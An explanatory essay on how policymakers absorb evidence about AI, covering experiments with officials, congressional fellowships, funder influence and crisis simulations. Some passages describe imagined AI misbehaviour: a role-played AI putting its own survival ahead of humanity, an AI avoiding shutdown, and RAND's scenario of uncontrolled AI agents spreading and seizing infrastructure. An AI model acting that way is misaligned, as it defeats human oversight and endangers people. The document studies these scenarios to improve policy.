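Studies in other countries suggest when officials act on evidence. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian municipalities, whose mayors can adopt many policies on their own authority.

The first experiment tested whether officials want research by offering 764 of them, mostly mayors, the results of a study on early childhood programmes. To get the results, they could give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. They gave up more tickets for studies with large samples, and changed their beliefs more in response to those studies. About a quarter didn't change their beliefs at all.

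The second experiment measured effects on policy. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Such letters are cheap, and randomised trials had shown that they work. 38% of the invited mayors came. The researchers surveyed municipal officials 15 to 24 months later and found that 32% of the control municipalities used the letters. A mayor's attendance raised the municipality's chance of using them by 10 percentage points.

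The effect of the invitation itself is smaller:

effect of inviting = share who attend × effect of attending = 0.38 × 10 ≈ 4 percentage points

The 4-point increase amounts to about 33 additional municipalities among the 881, an impressive result for a 45-minute talk. But it is close to the smallest effect a trial of this size could detect, so the true number could be much lower or higher. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a recommendation without any research behind it would have worked as well.

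The mayors did not need a long relationship because they could order the letters once they were convinced, although the session was backed by a municipal association they already trusted. A member of Congress convinced by a talk on AI still has to win over hundreds of colleagues, so a continuing source of help is more useful to them than to the mayors.

In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) tried to change how officials judge evidence in general. Their subjects, though described in the paper as deputy ministers, were elite civil servants at the start of their careers, from an academy in Pakistan that admits about 200 of 15,000 exam candidates a year. Each received, by lottery, either a textbook on cause and effect or a self-help book. Both groups watched lectures by their book's author, wrote two graded essays, and discussed the book in an online workshop.

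The officials then chose between funding deworming and school computer labs, read a summary of a randomised trial that favoured deworming, and chose again. Among those trained in causal reasoning, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The other group did not shift in this way after reading the summary. The trained officials were also willing to spend four times as much public money on randomised trials, and half as much on data that show only correlations.

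The researchers took some steps to keep the officials from simply trying to please them. For example, they suggested choosing the computer laboratories, so the officials' shift went against the researchers' advice. *Training Policymakers in Soft and Hard Skills* (Mehmood, 2022), a later abstract, reports that a year after the training the officials were twice as likely to choose policies backed by randomised trials in their official duties, and tripled the funding for them.

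Officials who respond to evidence can still be wrong, however. The benefits of mass deworming are disputed, and a Cochrane review found little or no average effect on most of the outcomes it examined. A well-trained official would want to see that review before doubling a deworming budget. The training could also mislead officials who work on AI. No one can run a randomised trial of a catastrophe, so officials who have learned to discount other kinds of evidence might dismiss test results and incident reports that deserve attention. A course for AI officials should cover how to weigh these weaker kinds of evidence.

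Officials can also ignore good evidence that they produced themselves. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a nudge unit, mostly to improve letters and other messages to residents. The cities adopted the tested message in only 27% of cases, and were only slightly more likely to do so when the results were stronger. Whether the city had already been sending that kind of message before the trial mattered most. Cities that had been adopted the new version 67% of the time, compared with 12% when the message was new.

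The researchers mainly blame inertia. An agency can easily reword a letter it already sends every month, but somebody has to take on the job of sending a new one. For AI, this suggests adding safety questions to forms that officials already use, such as those for buying software, before asking an agency to create a new procedure.

### Courses on AI for congressional staff

Universities and think tanks now run courses on AI for policymakers. One of the best known is the congressional boot camp at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The institute's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022) describes the first one, in August 2022, when 25 congressional aides from both parties and both chambers spent three days on campus. Speakers included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and sessions covered subjects such as work, privacy, deepfakes, health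 care and competition with China.

A three-day boot camp gives aides time to ask basic questions without an advocate pressing them for a signature. But OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after the first boot camp, so parts of the course must have gone out of date quickly. An aide who met a helpful professor there could still call with a question in 2023, and that contact may have been more useful than the course material.

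Stanford HAI gives no data on what the aides did afterwards. If equally suitable applicants were chosen by lottery, researchers could compare the offices of those who did and didn't get a place, looking at the AI bills they introduced and the questions their members asked at hearings. As in Pakistan, the applicants who missed out could take a different course, so that both groups got some attention.

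### Fellowships and who pays for them

A fellowship places an expert in government for a year or more. At the 2022 boot camp, the law professor Daniel Ho noted that fewer than 2% of new AI PhDs go into government. Pay is only part of the reason. Ho described a doctoral student who gave up on a government career partly for lack of access to even one of the chips used to train AI models.

TechCongress, a non-profit that placed its first fellows in 2016, recruits people with technical backgrounds to work for members of Congress or committees, usually for about a year. Applicants who pass a competitive selection then interview with offices. TechCongress pays its fellows, so an office gets a technologist at no cost to its budget. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, runs a similar programme for specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. It also places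 fellows in federal agencies and think tanks.

Fellows can do work that outside advisers cannot, such as investigations that require someone who understands the technology and can also draft a letter for a senator to sign. The computer scientist Christopher Soghoian joined Senator Ron Wyden's office as a TechCongress fellow in 2017 and stayed on as an adviser. In 2018, the office exposed how phone companies were letting outside firms obtain customers' locations, and the largest companies promised to stop selling the data to the middlemen involved. But Wyden had worked on privacy for years and might have hired another expert without the fellowship.

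Evidence on outcomes consists mostly of such stories and of lists of where fellows worked and what jobs they took next. The lists show whether a fellowship brings technical people into government, which is a worthwhile target behaviour in itself, but not whether the offices made better decisions. Fellowships are also expensive. If one costs $120,000 a year (an assumed figure), the same money would provide the RPC to 75 offices.

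The main dispute is about funders' influence. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying for Horizon fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Critics said the foundation's concern about AI causing human extinction was drawing attention away from present harms such as discrimination. They also said the rules its allies favoured, such as licences for advanced models, could protect leading companies from competition. They pointed to the foundation's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon answered that it doesn't tell fellows what to think and that fellows work for the offices that host them.

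Both sides may be right, because a funder can influence policy without giving anyone instructions. Suppose that half of qualified technologists think extinction is the most important AI risk, but 80% of a programme's applicants think so, because they tend to hear about the programme through the effective altruism movement. Even a fair selection from those applicants would give Congress advisers who are more focused on extinction than qualified technologists as a whole. Congressional offices can correct for this only if they know about it.

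In December 2023 Politico reported that technology companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were also helping to fund AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has run science fellowships there since the 1970s. A company has a direct financial interest in the laws these fellows may help to write, which seems a more serious conflict than a foundation's opinions. Money from many unconnected donors would reduce both problems, and public money would avoid them. Until Congress pays for more technical staff itself, it will have to accept outside funding or go without the experts.

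### The case for evidence-based AI policy

Even a well-advised office can't use evidence that doesn't exist or that companies keep to themselves. In 2025 Rishi Bommasani, then a researcher at Stanford, and 19 colleagues proposed that AI policy should both rest on evidence and produce more of it. They recommended that governments:

- encourage companies to test models before release, with help from trusted outsiders
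- require large companies to publish more about their safety practices
- monitor the harm that AI systems do once people are using them
- protect independent researchers who test models in good faith from lawsuits and account bans
- strengthen defences that would be useful even without AI, such as computer security
- help scientists work out what they agree on

The proposal is about laws and institutions, and nobody has tested whether it would change legislators' decisions. But it would give advisers and fellows more information. For example, an aide who asks how often a model has helped someone attempt a cyberattack could look up the number in a public database rather than rely on a lobbyist's guess.

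A demand for evidence can become an excuse to do nothing. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of tobacco companies, which used inconclusive studies to delay regulation. The danger is greater for catastrophic risks, because the most convincing evidence would be the catastrophe itself. They also recommend judging AI by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to that of existing tools such as search engines. This works well for biological weapons, where a search engine is a reasonable comparison. It works less well for loss of control, such as an AI avoiding being switched off, because search engines pose no comparable risk.

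Their best answer to delay is an "if-then" rule, which states in advance what a government will do if particular evidence appears. For example, a law could require stronger security at any company whose model passes a specified test of hacking ability. Legislators can vote for the rule whether they expect a model to pass next year or never. They would still have to agree on the test and who runs it.

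## Simulation exercises and judgement training for decision-makers

In an AI emergency, officials would have to make some decisions within hours, with poor information and no precedent. If-then rules settle a few of these decisions in advance, and training might improve the rest. A tabletop exercise is a structured role-play in which participants make decisions in an imagined crisis or future. Judgement training teaches people to estimate probabilities better and notice their own biases.

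### How an exercise could change behaviour

*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports that emergency planners expect exercises to help both individuals and organisations. Staff learn a plan by using it, and organisations find gaps in their plans, training and resources. Suppose a minister in an exercise orders a data centre to be switched off, and nobody in the room knows which agency has the legal power to do it. In COM-B terms, the discussion has improved participants' psychological capability, because they now know about the problem. They gain the opportunity to act in a real crisis only if someone later drafts the missing power.

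Organisations often fail to act on the lessons of an exercise. Skryabina and colleagues note that health services keep identifying the same lessons from exercises and real incidents. Live drills have also exposed errors that discussions missed. In a discussion, an official can say "I would phone the company's head of security" without discovering that the number is out of date.

Organisers also hope that living through a simulated crisis will affect people more than a briefing does. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes playing an AI system whose values depended on a roll of the dice. After a bad roll, Adler's character had to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

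The most famous claim of this kind is about Proud Prophet, an American wargame of 1983 that ended in a simulated nuclear war. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, writes that it shocked the players and helped persuade American policymakers that they could not keep a nuclear war limited, but offers no evidence for this. That autumn, President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. The wargame's effect is hard to separate from that of everything else that frightened American officials that year.

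### A game of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the future of AI. Shahar Avin, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), devised it after a three-person role-play in 2017. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a standard game has four to twelve players and takes about four hours. Players act as elected officials and their AI advisers in major states, or as chief executives and their teams at leading technology companies. A game often covers ten to fourteen years in two-year rounds, so players get only five to seven rounds of decisions.

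Teams can act in public or in secret. For example, a government might propose a treaty while secretly paying for an attack on a rival's computers, and a company might move staff from safety testing to its next model. In the early versions, an expert facilitator narrated what happened, and the game typically continued until someone developed "radically transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes most of society in a practically irreversible way. Later versions have rules that determine each team's powers and resources, which technologies it can develop, whether its actions succeed, and which random events occur.

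*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. It reports that AI races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that corporate and national interests were hard to align.

The evidence for these patterns is the recollection of three facilitators, and people tend to remember dramatic games better than dull ones. The design of the game also affects how it ends. If the rules make rushed development more likely to cause an accident, teams that race will have more accidents, so the games can't show whether racing has the same effect in reality.

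Evidence from the players would be more useful. CSER surveys them before and after the game and promised to publish the results "shortly". The review also announced a separate evaluation by Mani and colleagues. No such evaluation appears to have come out. The players have included doctoral students in AI and staff at leading AI laboratories, but nobody has shown that they did anything differently afterwards.

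### RAND's exercises on AI crises

RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter, two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours in total, or an average of about 13 players per run.

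*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of these runs. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading around the world and taking over factories.

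The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted an assertive response that would pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If the attacker was an uncontrolled AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks, but the US could hardly do both. All four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could. In two groups, players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to help, possibly by destroying robots.

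RAND has also published results from other scenarios. The table includes two more American ones, from *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). The last row covers the exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026).

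| Scenario | Scale | Crisis | What players wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 runs, 50 players | Uncontrolled AI agents attack infrastructure | Faster ways to identify an attacker, tougher infrastructure and a response plan |
| Two Moonshots | 6 runs | China starts a $200 billion project to reach AGI within a year, then an American company claims to have reached it | Government experts who can check such claims, and a framework for working with AI companies |
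| Viral Uplift | 10 runs, 119 players | A virus designed with AI escapes and causes a pandemic, while others race to get similar weapons | Better biological surveillance and early warning |
| European exercises | 3 runs, 15 to 20 players each | Criminals use a government-backed model for cyberattacks, then an equally capable model with few safeguards becomes free to download | Agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, and an independent ability to test models |

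Only 17 of the 50 Robot Insurgency players were current or former government officials, and 11 of those played in the same session. The other players were analysts, many of them junior. The European exercises reached more of the people who would make decisions in a crisis, because all the players were senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands or France. They spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. They also had to decide whether to act against a company their own government had publicly backed and funded.

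RAND runs these exercises mainly to learn what governments lack, not to train the players. Smith and colleagues report no follow-up of participants, and Shamir and colleagues report priorities for governments rather than changes that governments made. A researcher could fairly cheaply check whether the three European governments had set crisis thresholds a year later, and whether similar governments that had not hosted an exercise had done so too. The comparison would be imperfect, since the AI break-ins of summer 2026 gave every government a reason to act.

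### What participants learn from exercises

Few researchers in any field have measured what people learn from tabletop exercises. *From Paper to Platform* (2024) reports that a search of a large citation database returned 418 papers on such exercises, but very few analysed data about learning. Organisers mostly ask participants what they thought of the exercise and whether they found it useful. One study of 33 experts in cybersecurity and related fields linked better performance to lower stress, but did not measure what they learned.

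Medicine has somewhat better evidence. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies of exercises that prepare emergency services for disasters with many casualties. Only one was a randomised trial. Ten measured participants' reactions and ten measured learning, but only two looked at behaviour after the exercise.

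Exercises can raise confidence without raising knowledge. After a tabletop exercise for trainee emergency doctors, average confidence rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, while the average score on a knowledge test barely changed, from 63% to 64% (*Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*). Only 13 doctors answered the second survey, so the study could have missed a real gain in knowledge. But a minister who leaves an AI exercise more confident and no better informed could be more dangerous in a crisis than before.

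Other results are more encouraging. Nurses scored significantly higher on a knowledge test after the programme described in *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses*. *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management* cites a study in which lectures improved preparedness more when combined with tabletop exercises. Officials who have just struggled with a simulated AI crisis may likewise pay more attention to a lecture on how evaluators test models.

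Exercises have rarely been followed by a real event similar enough to show whether they helped, but those in Manchester were. On 22 March 2017, 108 health staff, mainly commanders, talked through a new plan for distributing casualties among the region's hospitals. A week later, a live exercise tested the plan against a simulated suicide bombing and gun attack. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and 116 others needed hospital treatment.

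Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 health staff who had responded to the attack. Those who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who had not, and staff reported that following the recently practised plan had improved coordination. The researchers call this "strong objective evidence", but it is self-reported, and commanders may feel better prepared than other staff anyway. The results are still believable because the exercises were recent and closely resembled the attack. An official who rehearses one AI crisis, however, will probably face a different one, perhaps years later.

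### Whether race scenarios teach people to race

Some critics fear that games about an AI race make racing seem normal. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that merely describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and increase the risk of conflict. A game goes further, since players may spend hours looking for ways to beat a rival. They also face no real consequences if they cause a catastrophe in the game.

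In Two Moonshots, the same scenario led players to different conclusions. According to Predd and colleagues, players who worried mainly about falling behind China recommended speeding up American AI or hindering China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. This suggests that players' existing beliefs strongly influence what they recommend. But a scenario that opens with a Chinese crash programme gives players little reason to ask whether there is a race at all.

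Players of Intelligence Rising can see AI races go wrong, but each group usually plays only once, and players can learn the wrong lesson from a single game. If racing ended in disaster in 70% of games, about three groups in ten would still see it succeed and might leave more willing to try it.

Organisers could test whether the race scenario makes players favour speed by giving a random half of their groups a scenario in which China proposes mutual inspections. A month later, they could ask all players to divide an imaginary budget between faster AI development, safety research and diplomacy. If those who played the race scenario allocated much more to speed, that would support the critics. Until someone runs that trial, organisers could have each group play both versions, which is practical when a run takes only two hours.

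### Forecasting training

The best evidence on judgement training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It took part in forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. Some were randomly chosen to take a tutorial of less than an hour first. It taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, revise their estimates as news came in, and review their mistakes.

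The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

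In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock report that training improved forecasters' Brier scores, which measure error, by 6–11% over the control group. If someone gave a 70% chance to an event that then happened, a 10% improvement would lower their score from 0.09 to 0.081, equivalent to a forecast of about 71.5%. That gain is small but worthwhile for an hour of training. However, the forecasters were volunteers who liked making predictions rather than busy officials, and more accurate forecasts do not guarantee better decisions.

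### Training people to notice their biases

Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested a computer game and an instructional video about common biases, including confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes). The game let players make biased decisions, gave them personal feedback and had them practise. It reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced bias by about 19% at both points.

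These tests measured answers to set problems, and people may behave differently when nothing reminds them of the training. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) checked this by giving 290 graduate students a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after managers overrode engineers' warnings. Nobody told the students that the case was related to the training. Those who happened to be scheduled to play the game before solving the case were less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted their first impression.

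The case is similar to an AI company's decision to release a model despite a worrying test. But the students had no bonus or share price at stake, so the result can't show whether training would help an executive who badly wants to release the model.

### How policymakers respond to evidence

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville ran experiments with policymakers, practitioners and researchers, many of them at World Bank workshops. Participants estimated a programme's effect before and after seeing a study's results. They changed their minds more in response to good news than bad, and gave too little weight to how uncertain the results were.

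A standard rule shows how much uncertainty should matter:

weight on the study = prior variance / (prior variance + study variance)

Suppose an official expects a safety rule to cut AI incidents by 10%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a study finds a cut of 30%. If the study's standard error is 5 points, its weight is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8, and the official's new estimate should be 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 26%. If the standard error is 20 points, the weight is 0.2 and the new estimate should be 14%. Someone who ignores this difference in precision will rely too much on weak studies and too little on strong ones. In research by Hjort and colleagues, Brazilian officials did respond more to larger studies, so not everyone makes this error.

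Politicians may also be especially reluctant to abandon a failing policy. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2018) compared politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with citizens and found that the politicians were more inclined to keep investing in a project because of what they had already spent. The officials in RAND's European exercises faced this temptation when the model causing the crisis came from a company their government had funded.

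Correcting such biases may be harder with politicians than with other people. Christensen and Moynihan, in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, tested how Danish politicians and members of the public interpret policy information. Both groups tended to read the figures to suit their political views. Politicians who were required to justify their answers, which should encourage careful thought, relied even more on their existing attitudes and less on the information. Kertzer found that elites and the public mostly respond alike to experimental treatments, but the justification requirement seems to be an exception, perhaps because politicians have so much practice at defending a position.

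More evidence may not help either. In a related experiment with 954 Danish politicians, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) found that prior attitudes influenced the politicians more when they received more evidence. Neither experiment tested training like Morewedge's game, so politicians might still benefit from practice with feedback. A simpler remedy is to hide the details that trigger their loyalties. For example, an aide could show a legislator the results of a safety test without naming the company, ask what result would justify delaying a release, and only then reveal whose model it was.

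### Judging risks that have never happened

Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong, but catastrophic risks give them almost no such feedback. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year, another puts it at 5%, and ten years pass without one. The chance of that was 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% if the first adviser was right and 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% if the second was. The outcome is only 1.5 times as likely in the first case, which is weak evidence for choosing between estimates that differ by a factor of five.

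Skill at short-range forecasting doesn't remove this problem, since superforecasters and AI specialists failed to agree in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Starting from similar past events is also less reliable when people disagree about which events are similar. It is more useful to break a distant risk into questions that can soon be settled, such as whether a model will pass a particular hacking test by June. Officials can then learn from their mistakes, at least about the earlier steps towards a catastrophe. Training against confirmation bias should help too, because it teaches people to ask what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

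Officials also need to recognise when a rough probability is good enough. A precaution is worth its cost if

p × e × L > c

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, e is the share of that risk the precaution removes, L is the loss from the catastrophe and c is the cost of the precaution. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a $1 billion programme of inspections would remove a tenth of the risk. The programme is worthwhile if p is above 0.1%, so advisers who put the risk at 1% and 5% should both support it. An adviser who puts it at 0.01% should not, and no amount of training is likely to settle that disagreement soon.

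Estimates of e are just as uncertain, but an exercise can sometimes show that one is too high. If inspectors in a role-play find a dangerous model and nobody knows who can order the company to switch it off, the inspections will remove less of the risk than their designers assumed.
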